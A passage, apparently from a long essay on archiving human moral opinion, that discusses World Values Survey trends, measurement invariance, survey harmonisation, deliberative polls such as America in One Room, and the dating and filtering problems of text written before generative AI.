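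In the philosophers' surveys, the share of respondents who would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five fell from 68% in 2009 to 63% in 2020. But the 2009 survey covered 99 leading departments and the 2020 survey went to a much broader group, so the fall could come entirely from who answered. Only a comparison restricted to similar departments could rule that out.

### The wave now in the field

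This is a good time to build an archive, because both values programmes are collecting data. The World Values Survey (2025) launched its eighth wave in January 2024, beginning with Canada and Thailand, and planned to cover more than 80 countries by the end of 2026. National teams must raise their own money, and a year into the wave several, including those in Germany and Mexico, were still seeking funding. *World Values Survey* (2026), by the Greek research organisation diaNEOsis, already reports the answers 1,200 Greeks gave in March and April 2025, but diaNEOsis was still waiting for other countries' results to compare them with.

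The European programme started later. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* reports that fieldwork began in the first country in December 2025, that the other countries were to follow during 2026, and that the survey keeps its long-running questions. The UK is running both surveys this year, according to King's College London's July announcement, *Major new project to investigate how values are shifting across Europe* (2026).

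Archive builders could also add their own questions to the WVS. A researcher who leads the survey in a country may add up to 40, and need not live there. That would be enough to ask a random half of the sample why they chose a particular number on the justifiability scale and how sure they were. This would collect reasons from a carefully drawn national sample for much less than the cost of a new survey, but respondents would already be some way into a long questionnaire when they answered.

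### One question in Japan and Britain

The item on homosexuality shows what a long series can establish. The Japanese figures below come from counts of individual answers in the International Household Survey Network's catalogue entries for *World Values Survey 1981, Wave 1* (2021) and for the 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2019 surveys. These figures are unweighted and exclude people who gave no usable answer. The British figures come from King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023), which treats answers of 8 to 10 as "justifiable".

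| Year | Japan: answered 1, "never justifiable" | Japan: answered 8–10 | Great Britain: answered 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 52.3% | 3.7% | 12% |
| 1995 | 42.4% | 10.8% | |
| 2000 | 29.8% | 18.2% | |
| 2005 | 24.2% | 21.6% | |
| 2009 | | | 33% |
| 2019 | 9.5% | 48.1% | |
| 2022 | | | 66% |

In Japan, the average answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 2.6 in 1981 to 6.7 in 2019. Sampling error could nearly explain the small rise between 2000 and 2005, but not the change over the whole period. Missing answers cannot explain that change either. In 1981, 183 of the 1,204 respondents gave no answer. Even if all of them privately thought homosexuality justifiable, and none of the 135 who gave no answer or did not know in 2019 did, the share answering 8–10 would still have risen by about 25 points, from 18% to 43%.

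The English text in the catalogue changed slightly, from "statements" in 1981 and 2000 to "actions" in 2005, which seems too small a difference to matter much. Respondents read or heard the Japanese text, which a reader would need to check separately. The evidence for Britain is better because another survey asked a different question. *Public Attitudes Towards Homosexuality and Gay Rights Across Time and Countries* (Smith, Son and Kim, 2014) cites a series in which the share of people calling sex between two adults of the same gender "always wrong" fell from 64% in 1987 to 22% in 2012. An oddity in one question's wording would be very unlikely to produce the same trend in both surveys.

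A word's meaning can also change while the questionnaire stays the same. Some respondents in 1981 may have taken "homosexuality" to mean sexual acts, while some in 2022 may have thought of a married couple living nearby. Our World in Data's *Homophobic attitudes have fallen in Western Europe and the United States* acknowledges that it now sounds odd to ask whether someone's sexuality is justified, but defends the old wording because it keeps the series consistent. The Pew Research Center (2020) kept the word in its 34-country survey because it is easy to translate. Both reasons are sound, but neither addresses the change in meaning. The simplest remedy is to ask a few dozen people in each wave what they had in mind when they answered, and to archive their replies with the data.

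A more serious rival explanation is that people facing an interviewer may have shaded their answers towards whatever seemed respectable. They could have hidden tolerance in 1981 and disapproval in 2022, so interviews might exaggerate the change. Survey answers can differ widely from behaviour. In the Greek survey, 92% of respondents said they always or usually vote, while official turnout in the June 2023 election was 53%. Some of that gap may arise because voters are more willing to take part in surveys.

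Between 2018 and 2022, the share of British respondents who found casual sex justifiable rose from 27% to 42%, and the share for prostitution rose from 9% to 17%. King's College London presents these as changes in attitude, but the survey method also changed. The fieldwork table in GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* shows that British respondents in 2018 all answered an interviewer in person, while some in 2022 filled in the questionnaire online or by post. People may find it easier to express approval of casual sex without an interviewer present. But approval of fare-dodging and bribery barely moved over the four decades, and we would expect it to have risen if privacy simply made people more permissive. The increases are probably partly real, but historians should not rely on their size.

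For Japan, even the survey method is hard to establish. In the catalogue, the instructions for 1981, 2000 and 2005 are for an interviewer to read the list aloud. But the World Values Survey's description of its combined file lists Japan among the countries that used postal surveys at some point before 2012, and the instructions may have been copied from the international questionnaire. For 2019, GESIS lists only post, while the WVS lists post and web. Finding out whether a Japanese respondent in 2000 spoke to an interviewer or filled in a form would require the national team's fieldwork report.

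Sampling methods also changed. The European Values Study's *Surveys EVS* notes that early waves allowed quota samples, in which interviewers look for set numbers of, say, young women or older men. Since 2008 the programme has accepted only random samples. Quotas can favour people who are easy to find at home and happy to talk, but only an extremely large bias could explain a rise from 12% to 66%.

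The last rival explanation is generational replacement, in which older people die, younger people with different views take their place, and the average moves even if nobody changes their mind. In Britain this accounts for only part of the change, because views also shifted within generations. Among people born before the end of the Second World War, the share who found homosexuality justifiable rose from 7% in 1981 to 44% in 2022. Among baby boomers it more than tripled, to 63%.

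Even so, the members of the pre-war generation still alive in 2022 were mostly its youngest members in 1981, and they may always have been more tolerant than its older members. The generation figures can also be based on as few as 130 people, which gives a margin of error of eight or nine points. Following the same individuals would give much better evidence. The Dutch branch of the WVS is doing this with a panel covering 2012, 2020 and 2026, according to Mark Boukes's *World Value Survey* project page.

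So a large, real change in moral opinion is by far the best explanation for both countries. But the series cannot show why opinion changed. A British woman whose answer moved from 2 to 9 might have stopped believing that homosexuality is an illness, or decided that other people's private lives are not hers to judge, and the scale would record either as a rise of seven points.

### Does a question measure the same thing everywhere?

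Measurement invariance is the property that a question measures the same thing in different groups or at different times. Researchers usually test it on a set of questions that they believe reflect one underlying attitude. One example is the WVS items on homosexuality, abortion and divorce, which might all reflect how much freedom a person thinks others should have over their private lives. The standard model treats each answer as follows:

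answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the underlying attitude rises by one point. The intercept is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is zero. Researchers then check whether the groups they want to compare meet three conditions, each stricter than the one before.

1. Do they have the same structure? The same questions should belong together in each group. If answers about divorce go with answers about abortion in Britain but with answers about tax fraud in another country, the set does not measure one attitude in both.
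2. Do they have the same loadings? If a one-point rise in the attitude moves the answer by one point in Britain and half a point elsewhere, the units differ. When loadings match, researchers can compare relationships, such as how strongly the attitude goes with age.
3. Do they have the same intercepts? Suppose that two people in different countries have the same attitude, 4, and the loading is 1 in both places. If the intercept is 1 in the first country and 3 in the second, they will tend to answer 5 and 7. The second country will look more permissive although the two people agree. Only when intercepts match as well can researchers compare averages.

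The same test also matters when comparing one country at two dates. In Britain in 1981, 12% of people found homosexuality justifiable, compared with 14% for abortion and 18% for divorce. By 2022, homosexuality had the highest figure, at 66%, compared with 48% for abortion and 64% for divorce. A change in a single attitude to private freedom could explain this if it affects answers about homosexuality more strongly than answers about the other two. Otherwise, something specific to homosexuality changed, and an average of the three items would hide that.

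That average is widely used. The political scientist Christian Welzel combined the three items with nine others, on topics such as gender equality and raising children to be independent, into an index of "emancipative values". In 2016 José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested this index and Inglehart's older value scales on WVS data, and found that the scales did not measure the same thing from country to country. If Alemán and Woods are right, a ranking of countries by these scales may partly reflect how people in each country interpret the questions.

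Welzel and Inglehart replied the same year that the test was the wrong one. They argued that the index adds up separate things that together make a culture more or less emancipative, so it does not have to reflect a single attitude in each person. An index of living standards can similarly add up health and schooling whether or not healthy people are also educated. They pointed out that national averages on the index correlate closely with other things it should predict, such as how democratic a country is. In 2021 Welzel and colleagues added that many failures of invariance come from the limits of the scale. Where nearly everyone answers 1, the items have hardly any variation to share, so loadings shrink even if people understand the questions.

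That last point seems right about some countries. In Nigeria and Indonesia, only 2% of people found homosexuality justifiable in the seventh wave. But Bart Meuleman and other survey methodologists answered that a biased measure can also correlate well with democracy, particularly if the bias is larger in less democratic countries. The correlation therefore does not show that the measured differences between countries are the right size.

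For an archive, the critics' argument is stronger, mainly because of what its readers will want to know. An index whose parts mean different things in different places may be good enough for a political scientist who is predicting democracy from national averages. It won't tell a reader in 2050 whether people in 2026 accepted abortion, and that reader should look at the abortion question instead. In *Shared and Divergent Value Structures in Southeast Asia*, Bañez (2026) analysed six countries separately and found something in between. Broadly similar groups of moral, political and social attitudes appeared across the region, but the weight of individual questions varied from country to country. Bañez looked for patterns and did not formally test the three steps, but his result suggests that the first step may hold where the second fails.

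The test compares several questions, though, so it cannot be run on just one. Builders who plan to follow the calf question to 2050 should therefore also ask two or three related questions, perhaps about veal crates or separating puppies from their mothers, so that someone can later check whether the answers still correlate.

Survey organisers also make changes, for good practical reasons, that break the continuity of their own series. The European Social Survey is moving from interviews to questionnaires that people fill in themselves. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale* explains that, because of this move, the survey's version of Schwartz's questionnaire has been cut from 21 items to 20, with shorter sentences and a single gender-neutral form. Switzerland's branch of the EVS used both interviews and online questionnaires in 2017 and is using only online ones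 in 2026, according to FORS's *EVS in a nutshell*. If answers shift after such a change, nobody can separate the effect of the new format from a change in values unless some people in the same year received the old format. Running both formats is expensive, but it is the only part of the repair that later researchers cannot do themselves.

### Merging surveys without losing information

Harmonisation converts answers from different surveys into a common variable so that researchers can analyse them together, but it always discards something. The joint EVS/WVS file for 2017–2022 has 231 variables, compared with 474 in the European source file and 613 in the world source file, because it keeps mainly what the two have in common. That is reasonable for comparing 92 countries, but an archive that stored only the joint file would lose most of what people were asked.

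Reused survey data can also carry misleading dates. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) labels every answer with the last year of its wave, to make countries easier to compare. The American answers labeled 2022 were given in April and May 2017. India's fieldwork for the same wave took place in June and July 2023, after the wave's official end. These discrepancies are tolerable in a chart, but they would be a serious problem for someone trying to determine whether opinion changed before or after chatbots arrived in late 2022.

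The choice of cut-off matters just as much. Our World in Data counts answers of 1 to 4 as "never or rarely justified" and shows a fall in Britain from 61% to 15%. King's College London counts answers of 8 to 10 and shows a rise from 12% to 66%. Both are fair summaries of the same scale, but nobody could calculate one from the other without the original answers.

The following procedure keeps the convenience of a common variable and lets later users undo it.

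1. Save the source files exactly as the survey released them, with their version numbers. Beside them, save the questionnaire in every language used, the cards shown to respondents, the codebook, the sampling report and the list of known errors. GESIS is a good model here, since it publishes the questionnaires, a version history and a table linking each joint variable to its two sources.
2. Keep the real interview date for each respondent, or the first and last days of fieldwork if that is all there is. Store the wave as a separate field.
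3. Record how each person answered and in which language. The WVS requires translation only into languages spoken by at least 15% of a country's population, and in India interviewers used only Hindi. (Who goes missing as a result is a problem for sampling.)
4. Write down every conversion before making it, and put the result in a new column. Never overwrite the original answer. Where scales differ in kind, as "always wrong" differs from a 1 out of 10, leave them apart unless some people have answered both questions.
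5. Keep the different kinds of missing answer distinct. In the Japanese files, everyone without a usable answer appears under "no answer" in 1981 and 2005, under "don't know" in 1995 and as a blank in 2000. Only the 2019 file separates 113 people who did not know from 22 who did not answer. It is therefore impossible to tell from these files whether the Japanese became less unsure about homosexuality, which is a pity, since doubt may be an early sign of moral change.
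6. Keep the survey's weights, which adjust for groups that are over- or under-represented in the sample, and state what each one corrects. In IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), 48% of the Americans interviewed in 2017 chose 8 to 10. King's College London reports 44% for the same survey, and weighting is the likely reason for most of the gap.
7. Give every respondent an identifier that includes the original survey. The same Japanese answers are available from the WVS, from IHSN and inside merged files, and an archive that imported all three would count each person three times.
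8. Recalculate a few published figures from the merged file. If the American figure comes out at 48% when it should be 44%, somebody has probably dropped the weights, and it is much better to find out then than in 2050.

The access terms limit how much of this data an archive can publish. WVS data are free but not for commercial use. If a builder mixed them into an open collection, an AI company might be unable to use any of the collection lawfully, or might break the terms without knowing. It is safer to keep restricted files separate, each with its own licence, and to publish the conversion code openly. Users who accept the terms can then download the originals and rebuild the merged file.

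## Recording views before and after deliberation

Most people answer surveys without having recently heard both sides of the question. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988. By August 2023, organisers had held more than 120 such polls in fifty countries, according to *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* (2023) by NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago.

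Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the full procedure:

1. Organisers draw a random sample, stratified so that groups within the population appear in the right proportions.
2. Everyone in the sample answers a questionnaire before seeing any material.
3. An advisory committee whose members disagree with one another checks a briefing that gives the arguments for and against each proposal.
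4. Organisers assign participants at random to small groups. Moderators, whose training teaches them to hide their own views, take each group through the arguments and ask for more.
5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of opposing experts, who answer in front of all the participants.
6. Participants fill in the first questionnaire again, in private.
7. A control group answers both questionnaires at about the same times but gets no briefing and no organised discussion.

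Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, participants do not vote or try to reach agreement. Each person leaves with their own answer, which suits an archive. Mailing people the briefing would be much cheaper, but when researchers tested the parts of the process separately, those who received only information changed their views little or not at all.

A deliberative poll meets Rawls's 1951 conditions best on knowledge of the facts and a fair hearing. Private questionnaires also protect people from being punished for their answers. But the sample must include people with a personal stake if it is to represent everyone, and a 0-to-10 rating of support does not show how certain participants feel. Organisers also keep contested judgments, which Rawls would have discarded. Participants are probably more likely than usual to apply principles consciously, because moderators keep asking them for arguments.

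### America in One Room

The best-known example, America in One Room, took place in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019. Of the 526 registered voters who began, 523 stayed to the end. They spent the weekend in the same groups of about 13, alternating between group discussions and expert panels of 90 minutes each. They rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions.

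Fishkin and colleagues focus on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans started at opposite ends of the scale, and most Democrats were on the opposite side from most Republicans. Some views changed a great deal after deliberation.

| Proposal | Supporters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of refugees who may settle in the US | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
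| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live and work in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government bond to use at 18 | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

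The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The control group hardly changed, so neither the news nor the experience of answering twice can explain this. Among people who had started at 0 or 10, the gap between the parties narrowed on all 26. Some narrowing was inevitable, since people at either end of the scale can only stay there or move toward the middle, but the gap narrowed significantly more than in the control group.

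Organisers choose the topics, the briefing and the experts, and they could unintentionally bias all three. Immigration is the most obvious topic to check for bias, because opinion there moved markedly towards sympathy for immigrants and refugees. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge this shift but stress their efforts at balance. Some evidence weighs against a general bias to the left. The topics came largely from an earlier survey of what the public wanted presidential candidates to discuss, and participants moved to the right on economic questions. More than 90% of them also strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. But participants would find it hard to notice an argument that the briefing left out. A better check would be to have two committees with different politics write separate briefings, and to give each briefing to half the groups.

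The hearing also fell short of Rawls's standard. The sample consisted of registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part, although many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances.

People who attend may also differ from people who decline. NORC recruited both the participants and the controls from AmeriSpeak, its standing panel of American households, which had a recruitment response rate of 34% (NORC 2020). The participants also had to give up a long weekend. Before the event, they did about as well as the controls on five of seven questions about general political knowledge, and the two groups had similar opinions of people who strongly disagreed with them. This is mildly reassuring, but everyone in both groups had agreed to join a survey panel, so the comparison cannot show how they differ from people who never join one. An archive should at least keep the first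 questionnaire of anyone who answered it but did not attend.

### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed both groups until after the November 2020 presidential election. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By July 2020 the participants had moved much of the way back towards their original positions, and their remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's. The October 2020 and post-election questionnaires left out the policy questions, so the study has no policy judgments from a year after the deliberation.

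In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among the participants and by 3.8 points among the controls. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more politically engaged, and they found that participants followed the campaign more closely. But they estimate that the shift in policy views over the weekend raised the probability of intending to vote for Biden by only about two percentage points, which leaves most of the difference unexplained.

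When people return to their old views, it is unclear which answer an archive should count as the considered one. Fishkin and colleagues argue for the answer people gave just after deliberating, when the issues were fresh, because memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and media. This is a good defence if the purpose is to advise a government the following month. It is weaker if the purpose is to record reflective endorsement, because a view that someone drops within ten months has not lasted long.

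Still, people can return to an old view without having reconsidered it. A Republican who has forgotten what she heard in Dallas may go from 4 back to 7, and so may one who has since found a good reply to it. The archive could distinguish these cases by giving participants a later session like the nurse's second one.

The answers from before the event are the better evidence of what the public thought. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) discusses an objection by the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who argues that if deliberation changes many minds, many people who did not take part will disagree with the result and will not feel that it represents them. The usual reply is that the result shows what the public would think under good conditions. That may be right, but a historian who quoted the 34% in the table as Republican opinion in 2019 would be badly wrong.

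### What happens inside the groups

Groups can also press people to conform. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion among like-minded people makes them more extreme, because they hear a lopsided set of arguments and compare themselves with one another. Deliberative polls try to counter the lopsided arguments with mixed groups and balanced briefings, and the comparison by avoiding any show of hands. A private questionnaire spares people the embarrassment of dissenting aloud, though it can't stop them from privately giving in to the majority. After the weekend in Dallas, Democrats' warmth ratings of Republicans rose 13 points and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose 14, so some participants may also have softened their views out of goodwill rather than because of an argument.

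Researchers can test for some of these effects. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) defines homogenisation as a fall in the variance of attitudes and polarisation as a shift in the average towards the nearer extreme. To test for either within groups, a user of the archive needs to know who was in which group.

The fullest recent evidence comes from three events on a Stanford video platform, where software manages the speaking queue and gives each speaker up to 45 seconds. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyses two Community Forums that Stanford researchers ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook. In 2022, 6,342 people from 32 countries discussed bullying, harassment and safety in virtual worlds. In 2023, 1,529 people from four countries discussed generative AI. Both forums had large control groups.

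Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether discussion changes who agrees with whom or just moves everyone in parallel. For each question they took every possible pair of participants and checked which of the two gave the higher rating before the event and which did afterwards. They then calculated a standard measure of rank correlation, Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

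If everyone moves up by two points, tau stays at 1 because their order doesn't change. On the median question in 2022, tau was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls. About 62% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 65% when people answered twice without deliberating. In 2023 the figures were 66% and 69%. Tau was lower for participants on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, so the effect is consistent, but it is small compared with the reordering that happens without discussion. This fits what Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found when they asked about the same dilemmas a week apart. Without a control group, people using an archive would attribute far more changes of mind to deliberation than it caused.

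Disagreement fell on nearly every question in the control groups. Among participants, it rose on 39% of questions in 2022 and 9% in 2023, which is some evidence against a general pressure to agree. But Goyal and colleagues measured variance across all participants, so ten people in one room could still have converged on a shared view while views differed widely between rooms.

The researchers studied the discussions at the third event, Shaping Our Future, which involved 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities in 2021. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to code 6,232 statements from 116 groups. The models scored each statement as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2), and rated how well justified and how new the statement was. The researchers then compared the average statement in each room with the room's average change of opinion, controlling for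 the topic, the length of the discussion and the room's starting position.

Participants in rooms where statements were half a step more supportive ended up about 0.8 points more favourable on the 0-to-10 scale. On average, 28% of participants said nothing about a given proposal, and they moved in the same direction, by about 0.6 points. The relationship was stronger in rooms where speakers justified what they said, but new ideas made no detectable difference.

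These results could reflect persuasion or conformity, since either would move silent listeners towards the prevailing view. The effect of justification suggests persuasion, but the models scored justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", so a touching story could score as well as a sound argument. The event also had no control group, and some people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly. The codes are also debatable. When four graduate students judged whether 40 statements expressed support or opposition, all four agreed on only 15. GPT-4o was usually at least as close to the students' consensus as any one student was, but an archive should still keep the original words.

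Only Shaping Our Future could support this analysis, and only for eight questions. For the Meta forums, Goyal and colleagues could not cleanly match the discussions to the survey questions. Archive builders can easily prevent this mismatch by writing at least one survey question for each agenda item.

### What to keep

A usable record of a deliberation needs much more than two sets of percentages.

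| Material | What it allows a later reader to check |
|---|---|
| Both questionnaires, linked by a code for each person, for participants and controls | Who changed their mind, and how much people change without deliberating |
| Group assignments | Whether people converged on the view of their own group |
| Briefing materials, with the committee's names and comments | Whether the briefing left out a strong argument |
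| Recordings and transcripts, with a speaker's code and agenda item for every statement | Which reasons people heard before they changed their minds, and who stayed silent |
| Moderators' instructions, or the software's rules and version | Whether the format favoured certain people or arguments |
| Questions to the experts, and their answers | What participants took to be the facts |
| Invitations, refusals and withdrawals | How the people who attended differed from the rest |

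Linking each transcript to its speaker deserves the most effort, because it connects a person's reasons to their verdict. It also makes people easier to identify, for example if someone mentions an undocumented brother, so the full transcripts will probably need restricted access. Fishkin and colleagues have openly deposited the data behind their follow-up study, and an archive could do the same with questionnaires after removing identifying details.

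Transcripts don't replace individual rationales, however, because people in a discussion choose arguments they expect to persuade others, and many say nothing. Both questionnaires should therefore ask people to explain a few of their answers in their own words.

### Policies and moral questions

Nearly all the questions at these events concern policy, and support for a policy is an unreliable guide to a moral judgment. Democrats turned against bonds for newborns partly because they worried about the cost and the national debt, and they may have cared about poor children as much as before. Some topics are closer to morality, such as whether people with felony convictions should get back the right to vote, which is partly about what people deserve after punishment. Republican support for this rose from 35% to 58% in NORC's 2023 poll of nearly 600 Americans, but a participant could support it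 because it might reduce reoffending.

An archive would do better to hold its own deliberative polls and to ask about policy, morality and fact separately. On calves, it could ask whether the government should ban early separation, whether early separation is wrong, and whether calves that stay with the herd catch more infections. Suppose the nurse attends, hears a vet dispute her belief about infections, and changes her answers to the last two questions. A reader in 2050 would have a good idea of why she changed her moral judgment. Choosing the panel would be harder than for a trade agreement, because expertise about calves does not settle what people owe them. The organisers would probably need farmers and vets, but also people who disagree about the moral standing of animals.

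### Global Dialogues

A weekend like the one in Dallas is expensive and covers one country. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its 2025 work, describes a much broader and quicker approach. The non-profit held six Global Dialogues that year about what people want from AI, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. It says it designed them to capture "considered judgments after exposure to tradeoffs, disagreement, and collective reasoning".

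It seems too strong to describe the answers in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* as considered judgments. According to the project's web page, participants come from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and spend 15 to 60 minutes on discussion and consensus-building through an online platform called Remesh. The page mentions no balanced briefing, opposing experts or control group. An hour of discussion may well make people think harder than an ordinary survey does, but to show this, the organisers would need to ask the same questions before and after the discussion and compare the changes with those in a control group. Until then, an archive should store the answers as dated opinions and describe the session in which people gave them.

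The project's published summaries are hard to reconcile, but its dataset is open. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives seven rounds and more than 6,000 people, while the review gives six rounds and more than 10,000. The Collective Intelligence Project has said that one round had 1,000 people, which fits the index better, and the review may include participants from other work. The review also reports that 58% of people agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% trust chatbots more than elected representatives, but only 37% agree that AI could make better decisions than their government representatives. Differences in question wording or round may explain the gap. Anyone adding these results to an archive should take them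 from the data files rather than the summaries, and include the exact question and date.

The index is based on a new sample every other month, so it cannot show which individuals changed their minds. The organisation planned to introduce panels in 2026 so that it could question the same people repeatedly. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have published any results from the panels.

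## Preserving text written before generative AI

Surveys and deliberative polls record people's answers to questions. People also argue about right and wrong unprompted in books, letters and forum posts, which an archive can collect decades later. Text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, is especially attractive because it was almost certainly written without a chatbot.

Programmers compare text written before generative AI to low-background steel. Nuclear tests, beginning with the Trinity test in 1945, released radioactive isotopes that contaminate new steel, so makers of sensitive detectors look for older metal, often from ships that sank before the tests. The programmer and artist Kyle McDonald compared this steel to data from before 2022 less than a week after ChatGPT appeared, according to *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (2025). In March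 2023 another programmer, John Graham-Cumming, set up a website called Low-background Steel to list sources of text, images and video that predate the spread of AI-generated material. The sources include Project Gutenberg, a free library of e-books, and a copy of Wikipedia from before ChatGPT.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages from snapshots that the non-profit Common Crawl took between January 2019 and August 2026. After correcting for the errors of AI-text detectors, they estimate that the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least linked ones. The least linked group includes personal sites and local organisations, where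 archivists would hope to find ordinary people's opinions, but also many small businesses, so some of the AI text may be marketing copy with no moral content.

The maintainer of wordfreq, a database of how often people use each word, ended its data at 2021 and doubted in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* that anyone had "reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans". That may be right for word counts from the open web, but it is too pessimistic about moral views, because an archive can still interview people. The comparison with steel is also limited, because old steel does the same job as new steel, but text from 2021 cannot show what people came to believe in 2026.

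### What a 2022 cutoff misses

Machines were producing text well before ChatGPT. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a widely used collection of English text from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Its largest source was Google's patent website, which machine-translates foreign patents into English. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English, although humans may have translated some of them.

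Patents contain few moral judgments, but automatically produced text is also a problem on Wikipedia. The Cebuano and Swedish editions contain millions of such pages, according to *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024). *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) reports an audit of 889 articles in many languages, which flagged 13.3% as the work of bots or of Wikipedia's translation tool. The figure was 41.5% in Swahili and at most 7% in most European languages. These estimates are rough because the audit relied partly on usernames ending in "bot" to identify bots.

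A cutoff date therefore gives the least protection in some of the languages where human writing is scarcest. If an editor used the tool to translate an English article about marriage into Swahili, a historian might mistake American arguments for East African ones. The damage may be small, since removing the flagged articles barely changed the researchers' measure of how differently the language editions present religion, but they audited only 15 topics for most languages.

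Some companies were already using language models to write web pages before ChatGPT, and nobody knows exactly how many. Visokay and colleagues' low estimates for the early years can't be used to find the number, because their method assumes that AI text was rare then and uses those years to measure how often detectors mistake human text for AI text. A cautious builder could stop at the end of 2021, as wordfreq did, and lose only eleven months of text. A better approach would be to keep later text too and label each item with whatever is known about how it was produced. A machine translation of a person's argument, for example, is still evidence of that person's view, though poor evidence of their wording.

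### Date of writing and date of capture

A snapshot's date is when somebody copied the text. It proves that the text existed by then, which is enough to rule out a chatbot as the author if the snapshot predates chatbots, but it does not show when anyone held the view. Suppose a page in the April 2019 snapshot argues that taking calves from their mothers is cruel. Its author may have written it that month or in 1998, so a historian who counted every such page as an opinion from 2019 would date the concern too late.

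Dodge and colleagues found that it is often impossible to determine when a web page was written, so they used the date on which the Internet Archive first recorded its address. By that measure, 92% of a large sample from C4 dated from 2011 to 2019, and a noticeable amount was ten to twenty years old. But the Internet Archive had recorded only about 65% of the addresses, sometimes many months after the page appeared. This date can also be too early, since an address first recorded in 2005 may hold text rewritten in 2018.

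| Holding | What its date establishes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshots | The page was online during the crawl | When somebody wrote it, and often who |
| August 2022 Wikipedia dump | Articles had this wording by August 2022; the full edit history dates every change | Whether the text expresses anyone's own view |
| Project Gutenberg | Author and title, which usually lead to a year of first publication | Which edition the volunteers copied |
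| Forum archives | The time of each post | Whether the author edited it later, and who the author was |
| Scanned library books | The year of printing | The year of writing, if the book is a reprint |

Forum archives are the most useful of these for recent moral views. Each post has a date, and people often give a verdict with reasons. The Reddit dilemmas that Russo and colleagues collected come from late 2024, when commenters could already consult chatbots. The same forum's posts from before November 2022 would be a better starting point. Wikipedia is less useful because its rules require editors to describe moral disputes without taking sides. The talk pages, where editors argue about articles, contain more opinion, but the most commonly used download leaves them out.

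Old books can be hard to date. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes an attempt to build a collection of Chinese texts composed before 1840. The open collections gave no publication dates, so Liu first assigned each book to whichever dynasty its opening lines mentioned first. Under this rule, the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, counted as a mention of the Liang dynasty (502–557). The resulting collection contained hardly anything from after 1644 except scattered material from well after 1840, some of it from the twentieth century.

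Liu then had a language model classify books from their titles, catalogue entries and first 160 characters, and wrote rules to delete books and paragraphs that mentioned later reigns or modern scholars. The rules worked for the names they covered, but when Liu searched for other signs of later writing, the search found at least four whole books from after 1840, later prefaces, and a medical classic that still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. An archive that reuses old books should record the dates of composition and of the edition separately, and should test its dating with evidence its rules did not use.

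Builders also need to know what earlier collectors removed. C4's creators deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues found that this disproportionately excluded African American English and writing about LGBTQ+ identities. A historian who used the cleaned version to study attitudes to homosexuality would miss some of the most relevant pages. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) describes a less obvious filter, which keeps text that resembles sources such as Wikipedia. Such filters tend to drop writing by people from poorer, less educated and rural areas.

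The unfiltered snapshot is therefore the one to preserve, with any filter stored as a separate label. Desai and colleagues point out that AI developers have copied C4 so often that its text is unlikely to disappear, and such a dataset may hold the only surviving copy of a deleted page. But the copies usually lack images and information about where the text came from, and most of the writers never consented to having their text collected.

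### Tracking moral sentiment through words

Nobody can read millions of books, so researchers look for moral views in patterns of words. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) did this for English books from 1800 to 1999, using a four-step method.

1. For each decade, software turns every word into a list of numbers, called a word embedding. Words that appear in similar company get similar numbers. The embeddings for different decades are then rotated so that they line up.
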